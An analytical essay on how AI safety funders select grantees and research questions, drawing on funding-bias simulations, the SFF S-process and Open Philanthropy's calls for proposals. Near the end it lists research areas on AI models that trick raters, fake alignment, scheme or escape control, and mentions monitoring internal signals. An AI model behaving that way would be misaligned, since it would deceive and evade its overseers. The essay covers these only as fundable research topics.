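One hundred scientists investigate a true hypothesis over 400 rounds. A typical scientist's experiment supports it 55% of the time, but the rate varies from person to person. The company prefers the opposite conclusion. It tracks the results of the scientists it funds and becomes more likely to fund a scientist again if her result favoured that conclusion. Because it learns nothing about scientists it has not funded, it chooses at random half of the time to find new ones. That share is high because a few experiments reveal little about someone's method. A company that started without information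 and never chose at random failed to exploit the community.

Each scientist starts with a random number of points, up to 1,000, for each side of the question. Every funded experiment adds one point to the side it supports, and everyone believes the side with more points. The company's ignorance didn't protect the community, although Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had expected it to. When the company was the only funder, scientists moved away from the truth, and where methods varied a lot, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. Diversity matters for the same reason as before. If the standard deviation of the scientists' rates were 0.02, fewer than one in a hundred would have a method that leaned the wrong way. At 0.1, nearly a third would, and a patient funder could find them.

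They also tried a funder that chose scientists at random. On its own, it led the community to the truth in the runs they tracked over time, though less reliably when the community was more diverse. If such a funder backs 50 scientists a round, the truth gains about five points more than its rival each round, or 2,000 over the whole run, which is enough to overturn any starting belief. When a random funder and the company both funded scientists, the community took longer to agree on the truth and sometimes never did, but the company needed a more diverse community to win than it did alone.

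The random funder succeeds because the average scientist in this simulation leans toward the truth. A lottery can remove bias that funders introduce, but if most methods leaned the wrong way, it would mostly fund those methods. Most real proposals for lotteries also begin with a quality check, and the reviewers could bring selection back in. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not test an independent funder that rewards merit, so their results neither confirm nor contradict that part of the earlier work. They call for more modelling before anyone adopts random funding on this basis.

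In Holman and Bruner's version, unfunded researchers keep running 50 to 100 trials a round, whereas in this one only funded scientists produce evidence. Much AI safety research outside companies and governments is closer to this version, since a researcher without a grant may have to find other work.

### What changes when the funder believes in its cause

Unlike a drug company, a cause funder backs a conclusion because it thinks the conclusion is true, and it may be right. Suppose researchers are choosing between "advanced AI is likely to escape human control" and "it is not". If the funder favours the true claim, the same steps of funding, output and imitation bring the field to the truth sooner. The mechanism is just as strong, but we can't presume that it does harm. In the simulation, the programmer decides which treatment is better, but researchers in the field don't know which claim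 is true and would see the same events whether the funder was right or wrong.

If a funder selects for agreement instead of profit, it can find suitable people more easily. A company has to infer a scientist's bias from her results, but many AI risk researchers state their views publicly before they apply for funding. The funder would therefore need little time to learn what the company described by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had to learn.

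Choosing researchers by their beliefs affects results less directly than choosing them by their methods. The company in Holman and Bruner's simulation selects by method, and the method distorts the data. A belief need not distort the data, because a sound test gives a believer and a sceptic the same result. Selecting researchers who agree with the funder biases the evidence only where people with different beliefs also work differently, for example by testing models under stronger or weaker incentives to deceive. The danger is greatest in forecasting and in arguments about future systems, which rely heavily on the researcher's judgement, and smallest in experiments that other people can repeat.

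A sincere funder can lower or abandon its threshold when the evidence changes, unlike a company, whose threshold never moves because it will always profit from sales. The funder's flexibility weakens the feedback, but less so if the foundation's staff mostly read work by people they selected. Their view and the literature will then support each other while appearing to be independent.

The step in which newcomers copy productive researchers is probably stronger in AI safety than in cardiology. Coefficient Giving pays for training programmes as well as research, so it can influence what newcomers learn without waiting for its grantees to become prominent. The field is also growing fast, whereas in the simulation one person leaves for each who arrives, and the mix of methods changes slowly. When many people join at once, researchers who are already productive can pass on their methods to a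 large share of the field within a few years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that funded researchers tend to become editors and reviewers, who then influence which work gets published.

**Correction by experiment.** Every trial in the simulation gives some information about the true success rate. In the real case, CAST settled the matter because investigators could count deaths. No such trial exists for an AI catastrophe. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, a worried researcher can say that the danger lies further off or that precautions worked. A sceptic can dismiss warning signs as the product of artificial tests. Selection can therefore more easily have a lasting effect in either direction. Narrower questions are easier to settle, since forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked within months or years, and anyone with access to a model can rerun a test for deception. Researchers favoured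 by a funder would be less able to sway the field on those questions than on the overall probability of disaster.

AI experts as a whole meet the condition of initial diversity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. A funder that expected applicants to know such ideas would lose much of this diversity without asking about anyone's opinions.

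The people who apply for AI safety grants may already hold similar views. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field's direction as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing existential catastrophe as a moral priority. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks and a risk of intellectual monoculture. If all the applicants already agree, a funder can't tilt the field further by choosing among them. The selection would have happened earlier, when people decided whether to join the field, so a study comparing accepted and rejected applicants would miss it.

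These are arguments about how the simulation would behave, and a version with a sincere funder that revises its beliefs could test them. The existing models also derive from the same economic model, by Bala and Goyal, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, used a different framework in which researchers exchange arguments, and still found industry influence to be a plausible threat. But Schöppl tested the effects of steering research toward uninformative experiments and publishing only misleading results, not the effects of choosing grantees.

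### A well-meaning funder with limited sight

A funder can also narrow a field without preferring any conclusion. Shahar Avin, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, simulated such a funder in a 2019 philosophy paper, *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*. The simulated funder is designed to support only the most important research, but it can't judge projects that are unlike anything done before.

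Avin represents a research topic as a map on which each point is a possible project and similar projects lie close together. A point's height represents the importance of what the project would discover. Scientists work on grants of two to seven years, then move to the most important neighbouring project and compete with newcomers for more money. A completed project loses its remaining value, because nobody can discover the same thing twice. Major discoveries also make similar projects less novel and open up new areas elsewhere on the map.

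In Avin's simulation, the funder can judge only projects within two steps of past or present work. Avin based this limit on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers' scores fell steeply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. He compared several ways of awarding grants over 50 simulated years. These included a version of peer review that picks the most important projects the funder can see, a lottery, a rule that renews every grantee, and a "triage" rule that gives half of the money to the best visible projects and distributes the rest by lottery among projects the funder cannot see.

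On maps with 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery and triage produced more important discoveries than peer review. Peer review caught up with the lottery only when the funder could see further, and triage kept its lead even when the funder could see four or five steps. A funder with perfect knowledge did best when completed projects only lost their value. When discoveries also changed the map around them, it did no better than the lottery, because the best project when the grant was awarded might not be the best by the time it finished. *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* suggests such results are to be expected, since reviewers favour established topics and lotteries help scientists find new ones.

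Peer review also renewed existing grantees at a high rate, and both it and the rule that renewed everyone produced less over the long run. Newcomers were more likely to work on neglected topics because they had no earlier project to build on. Coefficient Giving's practice of renewing past grants and enlarging the best may have the same drawback. Avin may overstate it, however, since the scientists in his model are all equally skilled and gain nothing from experience. His funder also waits for proposals, whereas Coefficient Giving looks for gaps and recruits people to fill them. That could take it into neglected areas, but only where its staff can see a gap.

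Avin's simulation shows a field missing discoveries. It contains no false results, so it can't show a field converging on a mistake, as the heart researchers did. AI risk research covers a wide range of subjects, so its map is probably large. The findings a careful funder fails to support could be unfamiliar dangers or unfamiliar reasons for reassurance, and the model doesn't predict which. Avin warns against basing policy directly on a single idealised model, and his results apply to funders that choose projects rather than people.

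## How AI safety funders choose their grantees

According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving finds its grantees more through its own research than through applications. In 2026 it closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time searching for grantees. Its existing views can therefore affect a grant before anyone applies.

### From a gap to a grant

Hazell, who made AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years before leaving for the Astralis Foundation, describes the process in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Staff must first decide which dangers matter most and which parts of the problem need work. To fill a gap, they may then recruit a founder, design a new funding programme, or pitch the work to an existing grantee. Muehlhauser expects his team to spend most of the staff time it gains from its 2026 hiring round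 on this kind of search and the strategy work behind it.

The funder's prior beliefs probably have the most influence at this stage. If the staff think deceptive AI is the main threat, they will look for someone to build tests for deception, and they won't think to contact a capable researcher who considers deception unlikely. The funder's files will have no record of her, so even the near-miss comparison, which relies on those files, would miss her.

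Staff form their views by reading and by talking to researchers, founders, policy experts and other grantmakers. Some of these people probably hold grants from the funder they advise, so their advice may partly reflect its earlier choices. Inattention also affects which work gets funded. Hazell writes that every organisation has blind spots, and that a week or so of shallow research into an area nobody on the team had examined could turn up exciting opportunities.

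Staff also influence the proposals they receive. They may ask an applicant to expand one line of work and shrink another, or make the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Hazell quotes Jake Mendel of the technical safety team, who spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by pitching research agendas to promising researchers. Applicants who began with different ideas could end up with similar plans.

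The investigator then has to persuade senior colleagues who know less about the subject. Hazell says a grant may look obviously good to someone immersed in an area but not to a busy chief executive, so a proposal needs an advocate on the staff. Muehlhauser has said the AI staff often disagree about which grants are good enough and have never decided by majority vote. An unusual project can therefore get funded if the right person likes it.

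Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance grants were the applicant's theory of change (how the work is supposed to lead to the intended result), track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It said that staff weighed these "holistically". None of the criteria concerns what the applicant believes about AI. But a sceptic who wants to test whether the danger is exaggerated would have to explain how that helps a programme meant to reduce the danger. She could soundly argue that the money might do more good elsewhere, but that would be awkward to write in a grant application.

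### Paying to train future grantees

In a forum post in late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to developing talent and basic research, because the staff were very uncertain about how large the risk was and what would reduce it. Training people commits a funder to fewer specific conclusions than paying for advocacy does. It also lets the funder influence who later applies for research grants.

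The best-known case is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when MATS was a side project run by some people at Stanford and had no permanent full-time staff. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and admits 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, including some at the largest AI companies and in government institutes.

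An admission rate of 4–7% means that roughly 1,400 to 2,500 people apply for every 100 places. MATS, not the foundation, decides who gets in, and it may choose well. But when an alumna later applies for a research grant, she has already passed a selection process that the same funder helped fund. If MATS favoured people who share its founders' concerns, someone studying only research grants would mistake the effect of that selection for the natural state of the field. Scholars may also change their minds during training because they learn something. A survey of all applicants before admission, repeated some years later, could separate the effects of selection and training.

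### The people who choose

Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including managers and advisers. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. While he was at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw staff reject or delay plausibly good enough proposals, because nobody had time to evaluate them. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, also said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund.

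The blogger Scott Alexander questioned this account when Muehlhauser advertised for more staff in 2026. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't give it to them. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want other funders, some are waiting for a review, and some could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet the funder's standard. Staff set that standard by judging how much each project would reduce catastrophic risk, so their view that there are too few good opportunities depends partly on their prior beliefs as well as on the projects available.

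Wealthy donors choose their advisers in a similar way. *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation between Austin Chen of Manifund and Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, includes the argument that donors entrust their money to people they already know well because they fear that strangers will exploit them. The precaution is reasonable, but it means personal acquaintance influences who becomes a grantmaker as well as who gets a grant.

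Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, tried in 2025 to measure how alike the grantmakers were. He read the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases, ten people with minor political experience and 15 whose background was mainly in research. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, for a total of five advocates. To the 15 researchers he added half a researcher for each borderline case and for three of the people with minor experience, for a total of 19, or almost four for every advocate.

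The ratio depends heavily on these weights. It is 15 to 1 if only the clear cases count, and 2.5 to 1 if all five borderline cases are treated as advocates and minor experience counts for nothing. Green-Lowe also used a broad definition of researcher that included some recent graduates, and he counted a few posts that Longview had not yet filled. Most of SFF's evaluators are temporary, and he left out the anonymous ones.

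He concluded that the staff's backgrounds probably explained why funders supported about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance. He had a stake in the argument, because Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to fund his group, though SFF recommended $288,000 for it in 2024. His ratio is a rough finding, but his explanation is an accusation, and funders may prefer research for other reasons, such as the tax rules that make money for lobbying scarce, which Open Philanthropy mentioned when it turned him down.

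The census also measured occupations, not beliefs about AI, so a staff of former lobbyists could be just as worried as a staff of former researchers. More relevant to grantee selection, he found nobody on the five funders' AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. In his account, a typical grantmaker has moved from AI safety research to an organisation linked to effective altruism, then to a funder from the same movement. In 2016, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the risk that its reliance on personal networks could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views", though it has grown a great deal since.

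Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related argument that AI safety researchers built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. If grantmakers and grantees both come from that world, they can share many views without noticing that outsiders would disagree.

Green-Lowe wanted funders to score applications against written criteria, as he had done when he helped American counties award money for homelessness services. Scoring would force staff to state what they value, and outsiders could then criticise those values. One grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for high scores, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a good rubric could also score the quality of the meetings. It remains unclear whether a rubric would reduce tilt,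 since a funder could write its prior into the criteria, though others would then be able to see it.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) moved only about 6% of the philanthropic money that Manifund counted for 2025, but its method could, in principle, weaken the influence of a donor's prior beliefs. Its main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, appoints several temporary evaluators, called recommenders, and divides his money among them. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) calls the method the "S-process", short for "simulation process", because participants can simulate many ways of dividing the money before settling on one.

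A round has five main steps:

1. People called speculators, whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen, review the applications and make small early grants to the ones they like.
2. Each recommender states how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more.
3. Tallinn does the same for the recommenders, stating how much he values giving each of them more to spend.
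4. Software allocates the money. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn a recommender gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar she values most.
5. Tallinn can make final adjustments.

To write the fourth step as a formula, let *x<sub>g</sub>* be the amount that applicant *g* has already received from everyone, and let *v<sub>i,g</sub>(x)* be the value that recommender *i* puts on the next dollar at that point. On her turn, she chooses

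$$g^{*} = \arg\max_{g}\; v_{i,g}(x_g)$$

which means the applicant with the highest current value on her own list. Because *x<sub>g</sub>* includes other people's money, she won't keep paying for something that her colleagues have already funded well.

Suppose two recommenders are assessing three applicants. The first recommender values the first dollar to a theory institute at 10, to a policy group at 6 and to a fairness lab at 0. The second values the first dollar to the fairness lab at 9, to the policy group at 6 and to the theory institute at 0. The value of further dollars falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $150,000 for the lab and at $200,000 for the others. The table shows how $200,000 would be spent, in thousands of dollars.

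| Applicant | $100,000 for each recommender | $150,000 for the first, $50,000 for the second | One recommender with the average of both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory institute | 100 | 106 | 69 |
| Fairness lab | 67 | 50 | 41 |
| Policy group | 33 | 44 | 91 |

With equal budgets, the policy group gets the least, although it is the only applicant that both recommenders like. This is because each of the other two has a champion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who served as a recommender, likewise wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that an applicant mostly needs to find one or more champions. By contrast, managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold, at one time 2.9. A project that one manager scored at 5 and another at 0 would not have been funded.

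A method that favors applicants with one enthusiastic recommender should give unpopular views a better chance, provided that someone who holds them is among the recommenders. SFF partly offsets this effect by adding a simulated recommender whose valuations are the average of everyone's. The table's last column shows why this helps applicants with broad but moderate support. The donor's weights also affect who gets money. Moving $50,000 from the second recommender to the first cuts the fairness lab's funding by a quarter, and Tallinn could do that without expressing any opinion about the lab.

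### Does it dilute the donor's prior?

Since 2024, SFF has tried to bring in different views by running a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track alongside its Main Track. Each has three recommenders, while the Main Track has six. The Fairness Track covers how AI could help people with little power, and the Freedom Track covers how to prevent AI from concentrating authority.

According to the allocations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Fairness Track directed $2.26 million in its first year, and about 93% of that went to nine applicants that neither of the other tracks funded, including university groups at Brown and Berkeley. The recommenders on the other two tracks would probably have given these applicants little or nothing.

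The effect was much smaller in 2025. Only about 28% of the Fairness Track's money went to applicants that the other tracks had passed over, and its share of the round fell from 12% to 5%. The Freedom Track's share rose from 17% to 41%. Outsiders can't tell how much of these changes came from the recommenders' own valuations and how much from Tallinn's decisions about whom to trust with more money.

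Both tracks broaden the list of concerns, but that isn't the same as looking for people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Mowshowitz, who served on the Freedom Track in 2024, wrote that he ranked freedom-focused applications higher but still supported whatever seemed best overall, noting that nobody can be free if they are dead. His priorities differed from the Main Track's, but he shared its worry about an AI catastrophe. SFF's new rounds for 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, also widen the range of causes more than the range of opinions about AI risk.

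Speculators filter applications before the recommenders start work. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Speculators consider their own judgement as well as Tallinn's priorities, which include speed limits and off-switches for AI. Mowshowitz adds that speculators get more money to give if the recommenders rate their choices highly. Speculators who share the recommenders' taste will therefore gain influence over time, much as researchers with the favoured method do in Holman and Bruner's simulation.

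Recommenders often come from the field they judge. Of the nine who agreed to be named in 2025, three had also served in 2024. Two others, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million that round, almost all of it from the Freedom Track, where neither of them sat. By Mowshowitz's account of an earlier round, recommenders also can't fund groups where they have a conflict of interest. Self-dealing therefore seems a smaller risk than recommenders judging work by the standards of a circle to which they all belong.

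Mowshowitz wrote after the 2021 round that most of its $9.6 million went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, and that the other recommenders, though conscientious and cooperative, largely thought in the movement's terms. He is a critic of effective altruism, so this is partly an accusation, but his account of 2024 is closer to an admission. He had well over 100 applications to judge, read most of them once, and spent at most an hour on the phone with a few applicants. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify a big accomplishment. On whether this favours insiders over outsiders, he wrote "Oh, hell yes," and added that he had tried to correct for it and probably hadn't done enough.

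The S-process therefore seems to dilute one donor's priorities more than it dilutes the premise that AI is very dangerous. That could change if Tallinn appointed a few recommenders who doubted the premise and gave them substantial budgets, because a project needs strong support from only one recommender. The process suits funding dissent better than a committee that averages its scores, but so far its organisers have mostly used it to fund other kinds of variety.

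### People who never apply

Even a funder with no preference among applicants would end up with worried grantees if only worried people applied. People who think the risk is small have little reason to spend a career on it. In the example of 1,000 researchers, half put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%. Suppose 40% of the worried half apply for a grant but only 4% of the doubters do, giving 200 worried applicants and 20 doubters. A funder that ignores opinions and accepts a quarter of each group will choose 50 worried researchers and five doubters. The average estimate among all 55 grantees is 18.4%, compared with 11% for the whole field.

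If the funder does favour agreement, accepting 30% of the worried applicants and 10% of the doubters, the average rises only to 19.4%. The funder is three times as likely to accept a worried applicant, yet its bias adds one percentage point, while self-selection adds more than seven. Anyone who looked only at the grantees' opinions would blame the funder for a gap that came mostly from who applied.

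Surveys that compare AI safety researchers with other AI researchers can't separate the two causes either, because people usually join the field before they apply for a grant. They can show whether a funder could find doubters outside the pool. Field's survey suggests that it could, since one of its two clusters of experts saw AI as a controllable tool. The survey of applicants suggested earlier could measure the funder's contribution if it took place before the funder made its decision.

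A foundation that only reads applications can say that it funded no sceptics because none applied. That excuse is weaker for a funder that also looks for grantees itself. Coefficient Giving recruits founders for projects that nobody has proposed, so it could also recruit a sceptic to examine whether current estimates of the risk are too high. It would have to believe that this project was worth more than the others on its list, and that judgement depends on how large it already thinks the risk is.

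In his 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that most people in AI governance were personally left of centre, which made work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected. He said that his team had looked for right-of-centre projects for years and recommended them to several donors, although Good Ventures had said that it was not the right funder for some of them. The team had found only a few that met its standard. One commenter replied that the team never met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Neither gave numbers, but the episode shows that the funder can notice a one-sided pool and look for people missing from it. The post described no comparable search for people who think AI risk is small, though Open Philanthropy had once run a contest for essays that might change its mind.

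### The funder's answer

Muehlhauser's main reply to the charge that Open Philanthropy chose only believers was that it had given money to "hundreds of people" who strongly rejected "fundamental premises" of its work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that some of them doubted that AI posed such risks at all. He added that grantees often disagree with one another and sometimes promote nearly opposite policies.

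If Muehlhauser's claim is even roughly right, agreement can't be a condition of funding. But the claim doesn't show how much dissent there is, because he linked to only one grantee who doubted the risk and gave no list, total or amounts. It is consistent with dissenters receiving very different shares of the money. If "hundreds" means 300 people and the funder has supported 3,000, one grantee in ten disagrees, and if dissenters received half as much as other grantees on average, they got about 5% of the money. If the same 300 were among only 1,000 grantees and all grants were equal, they got 30%.

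The subjects these grantees work on are just as important. The catastrophic risk programme covers engineered pandemics as well as AI, so the hundreds might include a vaccine researcher who thinks AI is harmless. They might also include a computer scientist who makes image classifiers more reliable and has never given much thought to catastrophe. Funding either would show that the funder tolerates disagreement, but would do little to balance the literature on how likely a catastrophe is.

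"Fundamental premises" is also a broad category. Grantees who accept that AI could kill billions of people may still disagree about whether the main danger is an AI system that escapes control or a small group that uses one to seize power. Muehlhauser lists that question among the funder's uncertainties. Policy leaves even more room for disagreement, since two people can share an estimate of the risk and want opposite laws.

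He has published no count, and a grants database records recipients and amounts but not recipients' opinions. An outsider could start with a random sample of AI grants, weighted toward larger grants, and look up what each lead recipient had said about the risk before receiving the grant. Sorting the results by topic would show whether those who doubt the risk study its size or something else. Many recipients will have said nothing in public, so someone would have to ask them.

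## Paying for some questions and not others

A funder that supports as many doubters as believers can still tilt a field through the questions it pays them to study.

### Ten considerations and five studies

Suppose ten considerations bear on the size of AI risk. Five raise it and five lower it, all by the same amount, so they cancel out. If a funder pays for accurate studies of four that raise the risk and one that lowers it, a reader who adds up the literature will find a net of three considerations raising the risk.

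Suppose she starts with a 10% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9, and each consideration doubles or halves those odds. All ten considerations together would cancel out and leave her at 10%. But the five published studies double the odds four times and halve them once, which takes them to 8 to 9, or about 47%. If she also assumes that the unstudied considerations resemble the studied ones, she doubles the score from +3 to +6 and ends up at 88%.

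Write *w<sub>i</sub>* for the weight of consideration *i*, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if someone has studied it and 0 if nobody has. The reader's total minus the true total is:

$$\sum_{i} s_i w_i - \sum_{i} w_i = -\sum_{i} (1-s_i)\, w_i$$

Her error therefore equals the sum of the considerations that nobody studied, with the sign reversed. Of the five missing considerations, one raises the risk and four lower it, so they add up to −3 and her error is +3. Repeating the five published studies with larger samples or checking them for mistakes would not reduce her error.

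The same mechanism can produce false reassurance. If a funder paid for studies of four considerations that lower the risk and one that raises it, a reader's estimate would fall from 10% to about 1.4%. A lopsided set of studies doesn't prove that the funder had a preference, because someone who picked five of the ten considerations at random would get at least four that raise the risk about once in ten tries.

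The example is unrealistic in an important way, because the funder knows in advance which way each consideration points. A real funder chooses questions before anyone has the answers, and a study of whether models deceive people may find that they don't. Choosing questions tilts the research only if the funder can guess the answers, or if it prefers questions that can produce only good news or only bad news.

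### What Good Ventures stopped paying for

The clearest public case of a donor removing questions from a portfolio dates from June 2024. Berger announced that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. His only example was research on the moral status of digital minds, meaning whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that people ought to take into account. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject. Berger did not list the other areas, but a commenter who knew some of them mentioned wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare and gene editing. Good Ventures said that working on so many strategies had "stretched us too thin", and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

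Moskovitz explained his reasons in the comments under Berger's post. He said he was limited more by energy, stress and political influence than by money, and that almost every cause he funded took some of his energy. He also had low conviction about some causes. He had thought for a long time about funding insect welfare instead of chicken, cow or pig welfare, and could imagine someone persuading him, but nobody had yet. He described the areas he dropped as lying "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential".

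He also saw drawbacks for the wider movement. He wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He still thought digital minds deserved moral concern and that the research needed little money, and he hoped another donor would pay for it. He complained that readers kept reducing his reasons to a fear of bad publicity, and he withdrew a remark they had read that way.

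One commenter suggested that Moskovitz give a lump sum to an independent organisation, which could then fund unpopular work without involving him. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team convinced him that critics would still hold him responsible. He said, for example, that people in San Francisco resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. His only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed Boudin.

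Oliver Habryka objected that the change worked as a blacklist. He argued that a funder leaving a topic should still pay for a group's work on other topics, but that Good Ventures was refusing people because of their association with certain ideas or communities, however good their other work. Habryka had a stake in the dispute, because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for several of his organisation's programmes. But Moskovitz partly conceded the point. He wrote that he had first tried to pick out individual grants, but could not predict at the time of a grant which ones would lead to results he regretted, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed".

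If Habryka was right, the gap was wider than the list of topics suggests. A funder that refuses a whole group, rather than just a topic, also leaves unfunded every other question the group's members would have asked. Others may then avoid the same subjects as a precaution.

Habryka also claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of centre, which he attributed to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. Later that year, Muehlhauser acknowledged a much narrower restriction. He said that its boundaries were fuzzy and might move, and that Good Ventures already funded work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship programme.

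Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. It became open to funding work on digital minds and agreed to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. Berger thought this changed little in practice, because by then Open Philanthropy was directing more money from other donors.

None of these topics directly concerns how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the withdrawal probably had little effect on estimates of the risk. It may have affected ideas about how to reduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who joined the discussion, argued that people might persuade misaligned AI systems to reveal themselves by offering them a deal, which would require knowing what such systems want. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that an AI would suspect a trick. Ozzie Gooen thought most questions about digital minds could wait until very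 advanced AI existed to help answer them. Informed people disagreed about whether the question was urgent, but for about 16 months the largest funder's main donor had declined to fund work on it.

### What the calls for proposals ask for

Published calls for proposals are the best guide to what a funder wants to know. The most detailed is Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which offered about $40 million over five months and closed to most applicants in April 2025. It listed 21 research areas in five clusters. Staff were especially eager to fund eight of them and set a high bar for three others.

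| Cluster | Areas | Especially wanted | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | 5 | 4 | 0 | Find inputs that make a model do what its developers tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Study when a model fakes agreement with its training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Use a model's internal signals to catch harmful actions |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimate the probability of very rare misbehaviour |
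| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Think more clearly about the risks of powerful AI |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 | |

The staff warned applicants that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important problems. This was a mild admission that they had favored some questions over others. One would expect a team with as few technical grantmakers as Favaloro described to produce a short list of familiar topics. Staff said they expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas, and the list shows what they requested, not which grants they made.

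They chose these areas because they were most concerned that AI systems might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and that current safety techniques would fail once AI became much more capable than people. They called the first danger speculative, with "plausible (but not conclusive)" reasons to expect it. Applicants might have to explain how their proposals related to these concerns.

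An outside analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants database in autumn 2024 counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. Of that, 68% paid for evaluations and benchmarks, the tests that measure what models can do. About $9 million went to everything else, including research on how models work internally and on making them robust, down about 80% since 2022. These figures are rough, because the analyst sorted most grants by name alone and the database was incomplete. The total is also well below Berger's $46 million for 2024, though he may have counted different things.

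A member of Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with most of the analysis and said that much of the concentration came from a single call for benchmarks. He defended the choice by arguing that test results could show people how capable models were becoming and so make them more willing to invest in safeguards. A benchmark can just as easily show that a model can't do something dangerous. But he mentioned only the benefit of results that show growing capability, so he may have expected mostly those.

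Grant totals from other funders are less informative about which questions they pay for. An analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round classified about $29 million of its $34 million, or 86%, as AI funding, and most of the rest as funding for biological risks. The analysis sorted 89 organisations by cause, so a group that tests models for deception and a group that drafts treaties both count as AI.

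A more recent call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, had a deadline of 25 January 2026. According to a summary, it offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years, for projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The subjects included law, policy, international coordination and strategic analysis. Strategic analysis could include a study of how large the risk is. A study that found the risk was small might save money, but it would not serve the call's purpose of reducing the risk.

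### Could the answer be that the risk is low?

Ten of the 21 areas in the 2025 technical call are for projects that build something, such as a better way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or to monitor its internal signals. These projects can produce good news, since a working safeguard makes AI less dangerous, but they can't show that the danger was small to begin with.

The other 11 areas ask researchers to find, measure or explain dangerous behaviour, and at least five of those could clearly produce a reassuring answer:

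- Researchers studying whether models trick their human raters were to find out how often this happens in practice and how serious it is. The answer could be "rarely" and "not very".
- Research on the "psychology" of models asks whether they have stable goals. A model without any would be less likely to scheme.
- Methods for estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour could give a tiny number.
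- Theoretical work on how training shapes a model could conclude that scheming is unlikely to arise.
- Conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI could conclude that people have overestimated them.

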